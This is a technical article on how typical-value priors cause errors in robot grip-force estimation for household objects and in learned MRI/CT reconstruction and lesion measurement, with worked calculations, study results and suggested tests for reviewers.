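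Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s². The friction coefficient is the largest sideways load a contact can carry, divided by the force that presses the surfaces together. The 2 stands for the two fingers, and the margin is a safety factor of 1 or more. The grip force must also stay below the force that would damage the object.

### A carton that is fuller and wetter than expected

Suppose a robot assumes that a milk carton weighs 0.5 kg and has a friction coefficient of 0.4. Each finger then needs to press with 6.1 N, or 9.2 N with a margin of 1.5. The carton may actually be full, wet from the fridge, or both:

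| Carton | Mass | Friction | Force needed per finger, without margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.5 kg | 0.4 | 6.1 N |
| Wet | 0.5 kg | 0.25 | 9.8 N |
| Full | 1.0 kg | 0.4 | 12.3 N |
| Full and wet | 1.0 kg | 0.25 | 19.6 N |

A grip of 9.2 N holds only the first carton. The margin covers a mass of up to 0.75 kg or a friction coefficient as low as 0.27, but not both, because the errors multiply. A full carton needs twice the force and a wet one needs 1.6 times the force, so a carton that is both full and wet needs 3.2 times the force.

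A margin of 3.2 would hold all four cartons but might crush them. Huang, Sui and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Regrasping Efficiency Using Prior Grasping Perceptions with Soft Fingertips* that a juice carton withstood up to 12.4 N, an empty can 6.2 N and a piece of tofu 3.2 N. If the milk carton is as strong as the juice carton, the robot has almost no room for error when gripping a full, dry one. No two-finger grip can safely hold a full, wet one, so the robot has to support it from below, use both hands or leave it where it is.

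Friction can be as hard to guess as weight. Huang and colleagues measured friction coefficients from 0.29 for the empty can to 2.03 for a half-full juice bottle, using the same soft fingertips. The can needs seven times as much grip force per kilogram as the bottle, according to the formula.

The formula also assumes that the fingers lift the object gently and hold it in line with its centre of gravity. An arm that accelerates upwards at 2 m/s² needs about 20% more grip. An object held off-centre tends to turn, and stopping the turn takes extra force. The robot succeeded in one of ten attempts when it gripped the tofu at random points up to 20 mm from its centre of gravity, and in all ten when it gripped within 3 mm.

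### Weight estimates from a language model

An early way to fill in the formula was to ask a language model. In *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 receives a short description of an object, such as "empty paper cup", and estimates its mass, friction coefficient and stiffness. It estimated 10 g, 0.4 and 50 N/m for the empty cup, and 250 g, 0.6 and 200 N/m for a cup filled with water. The cups actually weighed 3.6 g and 106 g.

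The program computes a target force of mass × g / friction coefficient, which is only an estimate of the force needed. The two fingers each supply half of this total, which includes no safety margin. The gripper closes to the object's width, which a depth camera estimates, and then tightens in small steps. Each step raises the motor force by a tenth of the stiffness times the step length. The gripper stops when the contact force, which it senses through the motor current, exceeds the target.

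Xie and colleagues tested DeliGrasp on 12 objects, from a paper aeroplane to a 900 g bag of rice, with ten grasps each. It lifted them without damage in 80% of attempts. The best conventional method, which tightened whenever it sensed slipping, succeeded in 55%, and gripping with full force succeeded in 28%. DeliGrasp was slower, averaging 14.1 seconds per grasp, including ten for the language model, compared with about 1.7 seconds for a conventional adaptive grasp.

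The system never lifted the rice because its gripper could produce only 16 N of the 19.6 N total force it had calculated. The robot could have detected this problem before trying by comparing the two numbers.

GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average, and this error acted as a hidden safety margin. A fine-tuned model and a better prompt reduced the average factor to 1.35, but the success rate also fell, from 80% to 75%. That is a difference of only six grasps in 120, so chance may explain part of it. However, the noodles and the taco shell had lower estimates than before and slipped more often. Developers who improve a mass estimate should check whether the old error was compensating for a missing safety margin.

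Four other objects were atypical. With the improved prompt, the model had to name a lighter and a heavier object, give the typical mass for the category, and then describe how the object differed from a typical one.

| Object and true mass | Original system: estimate, success | Fine-tuned with comparisons: estimate, success |
|---|---|---|
| Large avocado, 306 g | 200 g, 20% | 300 g, 100% |
| Wet sponge, 92 g | 20 g, 0% | 75 g, 90% |
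| Crocheted flower, 26.5 g | 10 g, 0% | 29 g, 100% |
| Piece of dense timber, 925 g | 450 g, 0% | 1,000 g, 100% |

The avocado result is a clear typical-value error. In the main test, the original system also estimated 200 g for an avocado that weighed 204 g, and it succeeded nine times out of ten. Told that an avocado was "larger", it gave the same 200 g and usually dropped it. (The paper also lists a typical avocado of 143 g but gives no grasp results for it.)

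The safe range can be narrow, as it was for the sponge. Fine-tuning alone gave an estimate of 50 g and a success rate of 30%. The new prompt alone gave 200 g, and the robot squeezed the sponge too hard every time.

The improved system succeeded only because a person had typed "larger" or "wet". Without that word, it would have had no basis for departing from the typical mass. A household robot has to detect that the sponge is wet without being told, and this experiment did not test that ability.

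### Force estimates from earlier grasps

*Exp-Force* (Shang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with examples. The robot photographs an object once and looks up similar objects in a collection of 129 that it has already lifted. A VLM then estimates the grip force for the new object from the similar objects' photographs, weights and measured minimum forces. Building the collection took about an hour of robot time.

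They compared this method with the same VLM working from the photograph alone. Each method chose a force for 30 new objects, five times per object, and every grasp fell into one of three classes:

- **Insufficient:** the robot could not lift the object, or it slipped within a minute.
- **Overestimate:** the grasp held, but its force was more than three times the minimum or more than 4 N above it.
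- **Appropriate:** the grasp held with less force than that.

| Method | Appropriate | Overestimate | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM with photograph only | 63% | 34% | 3% |
| VLM with earlier grasps | 87.3% | 1.3% | 11.3% |

The average error in total force fell from 4.0 to 0.59 N. For a champagne glass that needed 1.0 N, the VLM without examples gave between 3.6 and 7.0 N, enough to risk breaking it. For an opened box of crackers, it gave 5.5 N, 2.75 times the force needed, which crushed the box.

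In its reasoning for the box, the VLM recognised the crackers, assumed a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and used the standard friction formula. That assumption would have been reasonable for hard fingers, but this gripper has soft fingers that bend around an object, so the effective coefficient was well above 1 for most objects. The examples corrected this error because they came from the same gripper.

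However, weak grips became almost four times as common. They were most common with oddly shaped objects (24%) and cylinders (20%). Whether the new method is safer therefore depends on what the robot is holding, because gripping a pan of hot soup too loosely is worse than denting a cracker box. When Shang and colleagues switched on a program that tightens the grip after a slip, the robot held on to every object it had first gripped too weakly. A robot without working touch sensors would not have this protection.

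A grasp described as "appropriate" can still damage the object. A paper cup crumpled slightly at only 0.5 N. The 150 grasps also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the five trials of each object were much alike and the researchers inferred some outcomes from earlier trials instead of running every trial.

The examples are also a prior, though a more relevant one. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph cannot show whether an opaque bottle is full or empty, so adding more bottles to the collection would not remove this error.

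### Objects that look alike but weigh different amounts

In *D-REX*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) printed three look-alike copies of one shape with different amounts of plastic inside, so that they weighed 82, 125 and 218 g. The researchers then trained a separate grasping program for each weight and tried each program on all three copies.

| Program trained for | Success on 82 g | Success on 125 g | Success on 218 g |
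|---|---|---|---|
| 82 g | 75% | 30% | 15% |
| 125 g | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| 218 g | 15% | 40% | 95% |

Each program worked well only with the object weight it was meant for. Too much force made the light copy bounce out of the hand, and too little let the heavy copy slip. Testing each program only with objects of the expected weight would have shown 75% to 95% success and would not have revealed the problem.

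In the same study, a VLM's first guesses of weight were poor. It gave 500 g for each of four objects that weighed between 106 and 210 g, and 300 g for a 59 g toy brick. To measure mass instead, the robot pushes each object while a camera tracks how it moves. A simulator repeats the push with different masses until the simulated motion matches the real one. The resulting masses were within 12% of the true values for the six objects tested.

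This measurement is too slow for an object the robot has never seen, because it needs about 300 photographs, half an hour to reconstruct the shape and usually another 5 to 20 minutes to find the mass. A robot could do this overnight for the things it handles every day, but only if their weight stays the same, which a milk carton's does not. The method also leaves out friction. It sets the target force at each contact to the object's weight divided by the number of contacts. For two fingers, this equals the grip-force formula with a friction coefficient of 1 and no margin.

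Lou and colleagues report that two earlier grasping methods became less reliable as objects got heavier, while theirs stayed stable. One of the earlier methods assumes that every object weighs about 100 g, so its grip force does not rise with weight, and its decline fits the formula's prediction. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other method, because its original controller, which corrects a grasp as it proceeds, was not publicly available.

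Varying the weight during training helps, but it does not guarantee success with objects outside the training range. A third method, CrossDex, was trained in simulation on objects of 0.5 to 1.5 kg. On three lighter real objects, all the same shape, it succeeded in nine of ten attempts at 324 g, seven at 206 g and four at 117 g. The program that received the measured weight succeeded nine or ten times at each weight.

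### Four ways to choose the force

A robot can guess the force before contact, try a light test lift, detect slipping by touch, or reuse measurements from an earlier grasp.

| Method | Time in the studies | What it needs | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess before contact | About 10 s for GPT-4 in DeliGrasp | Camera and a model | The estimate stays the same for unusual objects |
| Light test lift | 10 s for a slow lift of 5 cm | Force or slip sensors | The fingers rise but the object stays down |
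| Slip detection | Less than 0.1 s per signal | Touch sensors in the fingertips | Repeated slips, or a force close to the damage limit |
| Remembered measurement | About 6 s per grasp, after a first grasp of 26 s | Touch sensors and a way to recognise the object | The load differs from the stored value |

**Guessing** requires the least hardware and is the only option before the hand touches anything. Its speed depends on the model and the connection to it. Shang and colleagues used a smaller VLM in their robot trials because the most accurate one's response time varied too much when its servers were busy. A robot should therefore have a safe default for when no answer arrives.

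A test lift makes a wrong guess mostly harmless because the object is still on or just above the table. If the robot grips the full, wet carton with 9.2 N per finger, friction can support only 4.6 N of its 9.8 N weight, so the fingers slide up the sides and the carton stays where it is. The robot can then calculate the friction coefficient as 4.6 / (2 × 9.2) = 0.25. Tightening the grip to 12.4 N per finger, the assumed damage limit, would increase the supported weight to only 6.2 N, so the robot must find another way to hold the carton.

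A robot can measure an object's weight only after lifting it off the table, because until then the table supports part of it. The lift also has to be slow. To measure the minimum grip force for each object in their collection, Shang and colleagues started at 0.25 N and raised the object by 5 cm over ten seconds, closing the fingers by about 2 mm after every slip. This procedure failed for ten of the 129 objects, including a drill, a bottle of bleach and a bottle of lotion, and a person had to find the right force by remote control.

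**Slip detection** continues to work after the lift, when a carton may tilt or a finger may move onto a wet patch. The sensor that Shang and colleagues used detects a slip within 100 milliseconds. If a robot is holding an object with no spare grip force and a wet patch halves the friction, the object slides about 2.5 cm in that time, before the fingers begin to tighten. The initial grip therefore still needs a margin. Grip force also needs an upper limit, because a robot that responds to every slip by tightening will eventually crush a fragile object.

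**Remembered measurements** save time when a robot handles the same object again. On the first grasp, Huang and colleagues' robot slides its fingers slightly over the surface to measure friction. It then lifts the object at 1 mm per second to measure its weight and centre of gravity. It can use these values to calculate the force needed at a different grasping point and lift the object ten times as fast.

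In a demonstration with two objects and three placements of each, the first grasp of each object took about 26 seconds and later grasps took 5.5 to 6.3 seconds, with no failures. A robot that relied on touch feedback alone needed 26 to 31 seconds every time and failed once in six grasps. Gripping with a constant force of 5 N took about 6 seconds but failed twice.

The method worked less well with liquids. Even after the researchers limited the grasping points on a half-full bottle of juice, two of ten grasps failed because the juice moved and shifted the centre of gravity. A stored measurement can also become outdated between grasps, for example if someone refills the carton. The robot can check for this by comparing the new load with the stored one during the first centimetre of the lift.

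These methods work best together. A guess or a stored value sets the initial force, a low test lift checks it, and slip detection protects the object while the robot carries it. With all three in place, wrongly assuming a typical value usually delays the robot by a few seconds. The error becomes dangerous when the robot skips the test lift to save time, or when a touch sensor fails and the robot continues without detecting the failure.

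### Contact with people

The best-known limits for contact between robots and people are in ISO/TS 15066, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016 for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It limits the force with which a robot may press or trap a body part to 140 N for the hand and fingers and 65 N for the face. It also limits pressure, for example to about 190 N/cm² on the back of the hand.

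The grip forces in the experiments above are far below 140 N, but a small force can still exceed the pressure limit. A gripper finger that presses with 19.6 N through a 1 mm by 5 mm edge exerts 392 N/cm², about twice the limit for the back of the hand. The pressure limits are based on tests of healthy adults that measured when they began to feel pain, so a designer cannot assume that the limits protect a small child or a frail person.

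A moving arm can exert much larger forces than a grip. If all the energy of an impact goes into compressing the body tissue, the peak force is

peak force = speed × √(effective mass × stiffness)

The effective mass combines the moving masses of the robot and the body part. With an illustrative effective mass of 2 kg and stiffness of 75,000 N/m, contact produces a force of 39 N at 0.1 m/s and 194 N at 0.5 m/s. The first force is below the limit for the face, and the second is three times that limit.

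A robot that overestimates its distance from a person can hit them before it slows down. Suppose a robot holds out a cup to a seated person and plans to slow from 0.5 to 0.1 m/s over the last 10 cm. If the person's face is 70 cm away but the robot estimates 80 cm, the cup reaches the face at 0.5 m/s. A force sensor in the arm can stop the motion after contact but cannot prevent the first impact. A designer can instead have the robot time its slowdown using the shortest plausible distance to the face.

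A robot that misjudges an object's weight may let go at the wrong time when handing it to a person. Suppose the robot assumes that a jug weighs 0.5 kg and releases it once the load on its fingers has fallen by 4.9 N, when the person should be carrying all of it. If the jug actually weighs 1 kg, the person is carrying only half the weight, and the other half drops into their hand without warning. If it weighs 0.3 kg, taking its full weight reduces the load by only 2.9 N, so the robot keeps holding on while the person pulls. The robot can avoid both problems by measuring the load just before the handover and releasing the jug when nearly all of that load has gone.

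Glass and shiny metal make distance errors more likely. Many depth cameras use infrared light, which passes through clear glass and bounces off polished metal in unexpected directions. The camera may then measure the distance to the wall behind a glass, or give no reading. If a learned model fills in the missing distance, its estimate may look like a measurement even though it depends on a prior.

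In the DeliGrasp tests, a gripper that relied on vision alone closed to the width measured by the camera. Even with ordinary objects, it succeeded in only 29% of attempts, partly because a small change in the grasping point changed the width. Around glass, a robot should approach slowly and use first contact to locate the surface.

### Robots for the home

The first home robots with arms differ widely in how much harm a wrong weight estimate could do. Roborock's Saros Z70, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2025, has a small arm with a stated limit of 300 g for clearing socks and similar items from the floor. Anything it drops is light and does not fall far. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a human-sized household robot, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. A robot of this size can drop a full pan from the height of a kitchen worktop.

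Figure, a US company that also develops humanoid robots for the home, presented its Figure 03 in October 2025 and said that its fingertip sensors could detect a force of about 0.03 N, the weight of 3 g. That would be enough for most objects in the experiments above, but not for the paper aeroplane, which needs a grip of only about 0.02 N. Sensitivity also does not show how quickly the robot reacts to a slip, or whether its software prioritises the touch reading over the expected weight.

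The grasping studies count dropped and damaged objects, not injuries, so they cannot provide an injury rate for any of these products. To calculate one, an assessor would need each manufacturer's records of injuries, drops, unplanned contact with people, and hours of use. The records should also separate autonomous work from remote control. 1X, for example, offers to have a person guide NEO through tasks that it cannot yet do alone. A human operator who sees that a carton is full can correct the robot's assumption, so a low injury rate under remote control would be weak evidence that the robot sets its own grip safely.

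## Checking sizes and structures in medical images

A radiologist usually cannot compare a scan with the inside of the patient, whereas a robot can check its guess about a carton's weight by lifting it slightly. Learned software can affect a scan at two points. In *reconstruction*, a network turns the scanner's raw data into a picture, and an error can hide a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue) or add one that does not exist. In *measurement*, software estimates the size of a structure in the picture, and an error can put a tumour in the wrong stage or hide its growth.

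### What the scanner does not measure

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs along many lines. An MRI scanner measures how strongly different wave patterns, from coarse to fine, are present in a slice of the body. Both fit the same simple model:

data = A × image + noise

The image is a list of pixel values, and A is a matrix (a table of numbers) that describes how the scanner combines those values into measurements. Hospitals often want fewer measurements because this shortens an MRI scan and lowers the radiation dose of a CT scan. But when there are fewer measurements than pixels, many images fit the same data.

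Suppose a scanner measured only the sum of two neighbouring pixels, and the sum was 10. The pixel values could be 5 and 5, or 2 and 8. Subtracting 3 from the first pixel and adding 3 to the second changes the image but not the sum. Changes that don't affect the measurement form the *null space*. Every image consists of a part that the scanner measures and a null-space part that it doesn't.

A reconstruction method has to fill in the null-space part, and a learned method fills it with what was typical in its training images. If neighbouring pixels usually had similar values, the network returns 5 and 5. If a patient has a small bright lesion in the second pixel, so that the true values are 2 and 8, the lesion is then missing from the image. If the training images often showed a bright blood vessel there, the network may instead return 2 and 8 for a patient whose tissue is uniform.

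*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) extends the null space to include patterns that the scanner records too weakly. If a pattern reaches the data at a hundredth of its true strength, the software has to multiply it by 100, which also multiplies the noise by 100. The software therefore needs a prior for such patterns too.

### Why data-consistency checks miss these errors

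Software can check a reconstruction by multiplying it by A and comparing the result with the recorded data. This *data-consistency check* would reject pixel values of 5 and 8, because they add up to 13. It would accept 5 and 5, 2 and 8, or 8 and 2, because

A × (image + null-space pattern) = A × image

The check is still useful because it catches any structure that contradicts the measurements. Haller et al. (2025) note in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* that networks trained with a data-consistency term are more robust. But passing the check does not prove that a lesion is real or that no lesion is missing.

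*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) tests whether medically important details can lie in the null space. The researchers used more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of MRI data, and simulated scans with eightfold acceleration. They took a detail from one slice, removed nearly all of the part that the scanner would have measured, and pasted the rest into another slice. The altered slice looked realistic but produced almost the same data as it had before the change.

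One such detail was a pineal cyst, a fluid-filled sac near the centre of the brain, which was visible in the test image but missing from the network's reconstruction. Blood vessels that the researchers added to an image also disappeared, while vessels they removed still appeared in the reconstruction. A substantial part of a mass from another patient, however, was measurable, so a network could not have invented that mass and still passed a data-consistency check.

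This experiment shows that such errors are possible but not how often they happen. The researchers chose details that would be hard to detect, and they simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil, whereas modern scanners have several. They also used a speedup factor of eight, while commercial tools typically speed up scans by a factor of two to four, according to Haller et al.

A better network cannot remove the ambiguity. If two images fit the same data, any single answer must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the difference between them. In the two-pixel example, an answer of 5 and 5 is off by 3 in each pixel, whether the truth is 2 and 8 or 8 and 2. An answer of 2 and 8 is exactly right for one patient and off by 6 in each pixel for the other. A network that becomes very accurate for the typical patient can therefore become less accurate for an atypical one.

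Iagaru and colleagues found no two real patients in the fastMRI slices with nearly the same data but different anatomy. Developers could in principle find risky scans by searching for such pairs, but here the search would have given no warning. The researchers had to create pairs by swapping the fluid-filled central ventricle between brains.

### Early demonstrations

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to the problem in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which tested six networks. They added small card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to scans, simulated the scanner data and checked whether the additions survived reconstruction. One CT network, trained only on pictures of ellipses, lost all of them. An MRI network called DAGAN blurred them badly. Another, Deep MRI, preserved them, although its training data contained no letters or card symbols.

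The researchers also used an algorithm to search for tiny changes to the input that would cause the largest errors. Deep MRI did badly on this test, as changes too small to see produced false structures that a doctor could mistake for anatomy. Networks that did well on one of the two tests tended to do badly on the other, so a reviewer needs both.

When Antun and colleagues gave the networks more measurements than they had been trained to use, three produced worse images, one did about as well as before, and only Deep MRI improved. A hospital that runs a longer scan to improve the image could therefore make it worse.

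These results show the worst case. A patient's scan is unlikely to contain exactly the noise that an algorithm searched for, and Antun and colleagues acknowledge that large statistical tests might show the resulting errors to be rare. However, reconstruction errors have also appeared without deliberate interference. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) reproduces two examples from earlier publications. One reconstruction added a groove to the surface of the brain, and the other removed the evidence of a tear in the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee.

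### Measuring hallucinations

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, define a hallucination as a plausible error, whether or not it affects the patient's care. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They argue that software that makes fewer harmful errors than a conventional method could still lead to worse outcomes, because doctors recognise a streak across an image as a fault but may think a false piece of bowel is real.

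Such errors barely change standard image-quality scores. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), for example, depends on the squared error averaged over all pixels. Suppose a network produces an image of 320 × 320 pixels whose values are typically off by 3% of the brightness range, and it also erases a lesion of 10 × 10 pixels that differs from its surroundings by 20% of that range. The lesion covers 0.1% of the image, so losing it lowers the PSNR only from 30.5 to 30.3 decibels.

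Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, compare small patches instead. Their method, also developed at the FDA, takes matching patches from the network's image and from a reference image made with complete data. It splits both into wave patterns and calculates how well they agree at each level of detail:

agreement = Σ(F₁ × F₂*) / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

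F₁ and F₂ are the strengths of the wave patterns in the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all patterns of similar fineness. Identical patches have a score of 1. The method flags the patch if the score falls below a set value at too coarse a level of detail.

Kc and colleagues applied this to brain scans of four children, using a network trained on adults. They also tested a conventional reconstruction without a learned prior and one with a hand-written prior that favours smooth regions with sharp edges.

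| Reconstruction | Acceleration | Flagged patches |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | None | 1.0% |
| Conventional | 2 times | 11.2% |
| Conventional | 3 times | 30.6% |
| Network | 3 times | 21.9% |
| Hand-written prior | 3 times | 21.4% |

At threefold acceleration, both priors reduced the number of flagged patches, but neither came close to the image from complete data. The hand-written prior did about as well as the network, so errors in the unmeasured part are not unique to learned priors. The table has no adult scans, so the comparison does not show how much the children's anatomy mattered.

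In a second experiment, two networks sharpened CT images of one patient after the researchers had reduced the resolution fourfold. The method flagged 3.7% of patches from the first network when the images were smooth, like those used in training, and 6.5% when they were sharper. The second network had better PSNR scores but more flagged patches, at 4.2% and 7.5%. In one image, the first network turned fat into what looked like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air in unexpected places, so this error could lead to a wrong diagnosis.

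These rates evidently include lost detail as well as invented anatomy. On the smooth CT images, the method flagged 36.8% of patches produced by simple interpolation, which only blurs an enlarged image. The result also depends on the settings. For another CT network, a lenient threshold flagged nothing, while a stricter one with smaller patches flagged several regions, where a medical officer helped confirm the errors. Because the method needs a reference image, developers can use it in testing, but hospitals cannot use it on a patient who has had only the fast scan.

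### Evidence from radiologists

Certified tools look safer in practice than the laboratory experiments might suggest. Haller et al. consider hallucinations "probably rare" at the acceleration levels recommended for clinical use, but say they have been poorly investigated. They compare today's concerns with earlier ones about compressed sensing, a now-routine way of reconstructing images from incomplete data.

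Some studies directly support this view. *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance* (Bash, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that brain measurements were preserved at 60% acceleration in a trial with several centres and several readers. Hospitals can also use the software to get more detail instead of faster scans. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla*, the pixel width fell from 0.4 to 0.2 mm while the total scan time fell from 10 minutes 14 seconds to 9 minutes 30 seconds.

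If a patient moves during a long scan, the image may be blurred, and a fast scan with a learned reconstruction may show more, so a slow scan is not always more accurate.

The evidence is limited because most studies assess whether images look good. Haller et al. compiled 93 studies of certified tools, covering 12,177 patients. Readers rated image quality in 94% of the studies, but only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Vendors supplied the studies, so unfavourable results may be missing.

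One of the studies that did look for small lesions involved 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, tumours that had spread from elsewhere. Readers missed five of the metastases on the accelerated images and were more likely to miss lesions under 4 mm that absorbed little contrast agent. The scan protocol was unusual because it gave up some resolution without saving time. Missing one metastasis can change the treatment of a patient with no other known metastases, though it may matter little for a patient with ten others.

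Medical images can be rated good or fair and still contain artefacts. Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI reconstruction tool. In that study, 94.5% of accelerated scans had good or fair quality, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. That percentage includes artefacts of every kind and is not a rate of wrong diagnoses. In two patients, false bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, but other images from the same examinations showed no lesion there.

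A reader study that addresses the actual hazard would ask radiologists to find and measure lesions without telling them which reconstruction they are viewing, then compare their answers with complete scans, biopsies or later follow-up. The result would still cover only the lesions in the study, as Kc and colleagues point out, whereas hallucinations can take many forms.

### MedVision: measuring from the finished picture

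Even a faithful image can lead to a wrong measurement. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can measure medical images. The benchmark combines 22 public datasets with 29,000 three-dimensional scans, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound. Models have to draw boxes around organs and lesions, estimate the length and width of tumours, and measure distances and angles between anatomical landmarks.

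For the size, distance and angle tasks, the prompt gives the number of millimetres each pixel covers, so the scale is not ambiguous. The prompt also includes an instruction to locate the end points before calculating the answer.

Yao and colleagues tested 17 existing models with public parameters, including several built for medicine, and their own model, MedVision-V0, which they trained on MedVision. MedVision-V0 had an average relative error of 26.0% for lesion size, ranging from 13.1% for one type of brain tumour to 33.1% for liver tumours. The best of the other models, Gemma 4, had an error of 72.6%, and all the rest exceeded 100%.

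To find the source of the errors, the researchers compared the points MedVision-V0 chose with the correct ones, then checked its arithmetic separately. They also trained a version that could use a computer program for the calculation.

| Task | Misplacement of points (share of image diagonal) | Arithmetic error | Final error | Final error with program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.5% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 6.7% |
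| Angle | 1.6% | 25.9% | 52.1% | 47.4% |
| Lesion size | 6.0% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 26.3% |

The program eliminated the arithmetic errors but hardly changed the errors in lesion size. The main problem was finding the edges of the tumour. The average angle error was only 4.7 degrees, and the high percentage error probably comes from true angles close to zero.

In a square image 400 mm across, a misplacement of 6.0% is 34 mm, more than three times the average error in lesion size of 10.5 mm. The model may have listed some end points in the wrong order, or placed a line of about the right length in the wrong part of the image. MedVision-V0 also had trouble finding tumours in the detection task, where its box overlapped sufficiently with the true one in only 40.7% of cases. A plausible size is therefore weak evidence that the model measured the right lesion.

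Comparing averages can also favour the wrong tool. Yao and colleagues conclude that MedVision-V0 substantially outperforms BiomedParse, a specialist program that first marks every pixel of the lesion. The detailed results are more mixed:

| Model | Average size error | Cases within 10% of the true size | Cases with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVision-V0 | 26.0% | 23.5% | 100% |
| BiomedParse | 52.4% | 36.4% | 66.4% |
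| Gemma 4 | 72.6% | 16.8% | 98.9% |

BiomedParse more often came within 10%, even though the researchers counted its missing answers as failures. When it gave an answer, it was that accurate about 55% of the time. A doctor can measure a lesion by hand if the software returns nothing, but may not notice a wrong number.

An error is more likely to matter when the lesion's size is close to a threshold. Kidney tumours up to 40 mm across belong to a lower stage than larger ones of the same kind. MedVision-V0's errors for kidney tumours average 27.5%. An overestimate of that size would turn 35 mm into about 45 mm and change the stage, but it would not change the stage of a 20 mm tumour. Yao and colleagues converted the measurements into stages and calculated their agreement with the true stages, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. MedVision-V0 scored 0.73, while no existing model scored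 above 0.36 on any of the three clinical classifications they tested.

The model was less accurate outside its training conditions. Its average error in lesion size rose from 26.0% to 36.4% for slices taken in a direction it had not seen in training, and to 34.7% for new kinds of target.

### How a typical size can hide tumour growth

Doctors often need to know whether a tumour has changed, which requires two accurate measurements. Many cancer trials use RECIST 1.1, a set of rules based on the sum of the diameters of up to five selected lesions. The disease counts as progressing if the sum has grown by at least 20% and at least 5 mm from its smallest earlier value, or if new lesions appear.

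Suppose a patient has one selected lesion, which grows from 25 to 31 mm. That is an increase of 6 mm, or 24%, so the disease has progressed. Now suppose the software shrinks its estimates towards a typical lesion size of 20 mm:

| Weight of the typical size | First estimate | Second estimate | Growth | Progression? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 mm | 31.0 mm | 6.0 mm (24%) | Yes |
| 10% | 24.5 mm | 29.9 mm | 5.4 mm (22%) | Yes |
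| 20% | 24.0 mm | 28.8 mm | 4.8 mm (20%) | No |
| 40% | 23.0 mm | 26.6 mm | 3.6 mm (16%) | No |

If the software gives the typical size a weight of 40%, its two estimates are too low by only 8% and 14%, which would compare well with the MedVision results. Yet it misses the progression, and the patient may stay on a treatment that has stopped working. The software would not report progression until the lesion reached 33.3 mm, although the correct threshold is 30 mm. A round lesion would by then be 37% larger in volume than at the correct threshold. To recognise growth from 25 to 31 mm as progression, the software can give the typical size a weight of at most about 17%.

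The same software can also hide a successful treatment, and a doctor who relied on its estimates might stop a drug that works. RECIST counts a decrease of at least 30% as a partial response. A lesion that shrinks from 40 to 28 mm meets that threshold exactly, but the software's estimates fall from 32.0 to 24.8 mm, a decrease of only 22.5%.

An error by a constant factor is less misleading, though not harmless. Software that reports every length 20% too short would measure the growing lesion at 20.0 mm and then 24.8 mm. The relative growth would still be 24%, but the absolute growth would be 4.8 mm, just under the 5 mm that RECIST requires.

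Random measurement errors can make an unchanged lesion appear to have grown. MedVision-V0's lowest average error for any lesion type was 13.1%. If errors of this size followed a bell curve and were independent between scans, an unchanged 25 mm lesion would appear to have progressed almost one time in five. In practice, the software may repeat part of its error on the second scan, which would make false alarms less common.

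The 40% weight is an assumption, not a value measured from any medical product. A reviewer can find a product's actual weight by plotting its estimates against true values, as described earlier. A weight of 40% would give a slope of 0.6.

### Tests for a reviewer

Physical test objects called *phantoms* are the simplest source of known sizes. A reviewer can scan spheres from 5 to 40 mm at several levels of contrast and compare the estimated diameters with the true ones. Standard phantoms with discs, wires and bars in a uniform background are good for checking scale, but Kc and colleagues note that they do not show how a network behaves on patients. A network might reproduce a disc accurately and still miss a small cyst between folds of brain tissue.

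Tests with inserted lesions check for the hazard more directly. To test reconstruction, the reviewer has to add the lesion before simulating the scanner data, because a lesion pasted into the finished image never passes through the network. The test should cover a range of lesion sizes and contrasts and include images from which a real structure has been erased, to see whether the network puts it back. Repeating the test with small changes in noise shows whether the result is stable.

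When an inserted lesion disappears, the reviewer can calculate A × lesion, the lesion's trace in the data. If this trace is smaller than the noise, no software can reliably recover the lesion from that scan, and the patient needs a slower scan or another kind of image. If the trace is clearly larger, the data contained evidence of the lesion and the reconstruction lost it. Antun and colleagues made a similar distinction by running an established conventional method on the same data.

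Inserted lesions are most useful for testing measurement software when they come in pairs. The reviewer can insert a 25 mm lesion in one scan of a patient and a 31 mm lesion in the next, then check whether the software reports progression. The reviewer can also insert a pair of the same size to check for false alarms.

Developers should report results separately for patients with atypical anatomy. The test set could include children, patients with missing or transplanted organs, and people whose brains have changed after surgery. Some groups are hard to find. The fastMRI annotations, for example, list only 38 patients with enlarged ventricles among thousands. A reviewer should therefore ask how many such patients the developer tested the software on, as well as how accurate it was.

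Testers can apply the rescaling test described earlier to scans by changing the pixel spacing recorded in the file and leaving the image unchanged. If the spacing changes from 0.7 mm to 0.9 mm per pixel, every length should increase by 29% and every angle should stay the same. Both spacings are plausible for a CT scan, so the test avoids the problem of absurd inputs.

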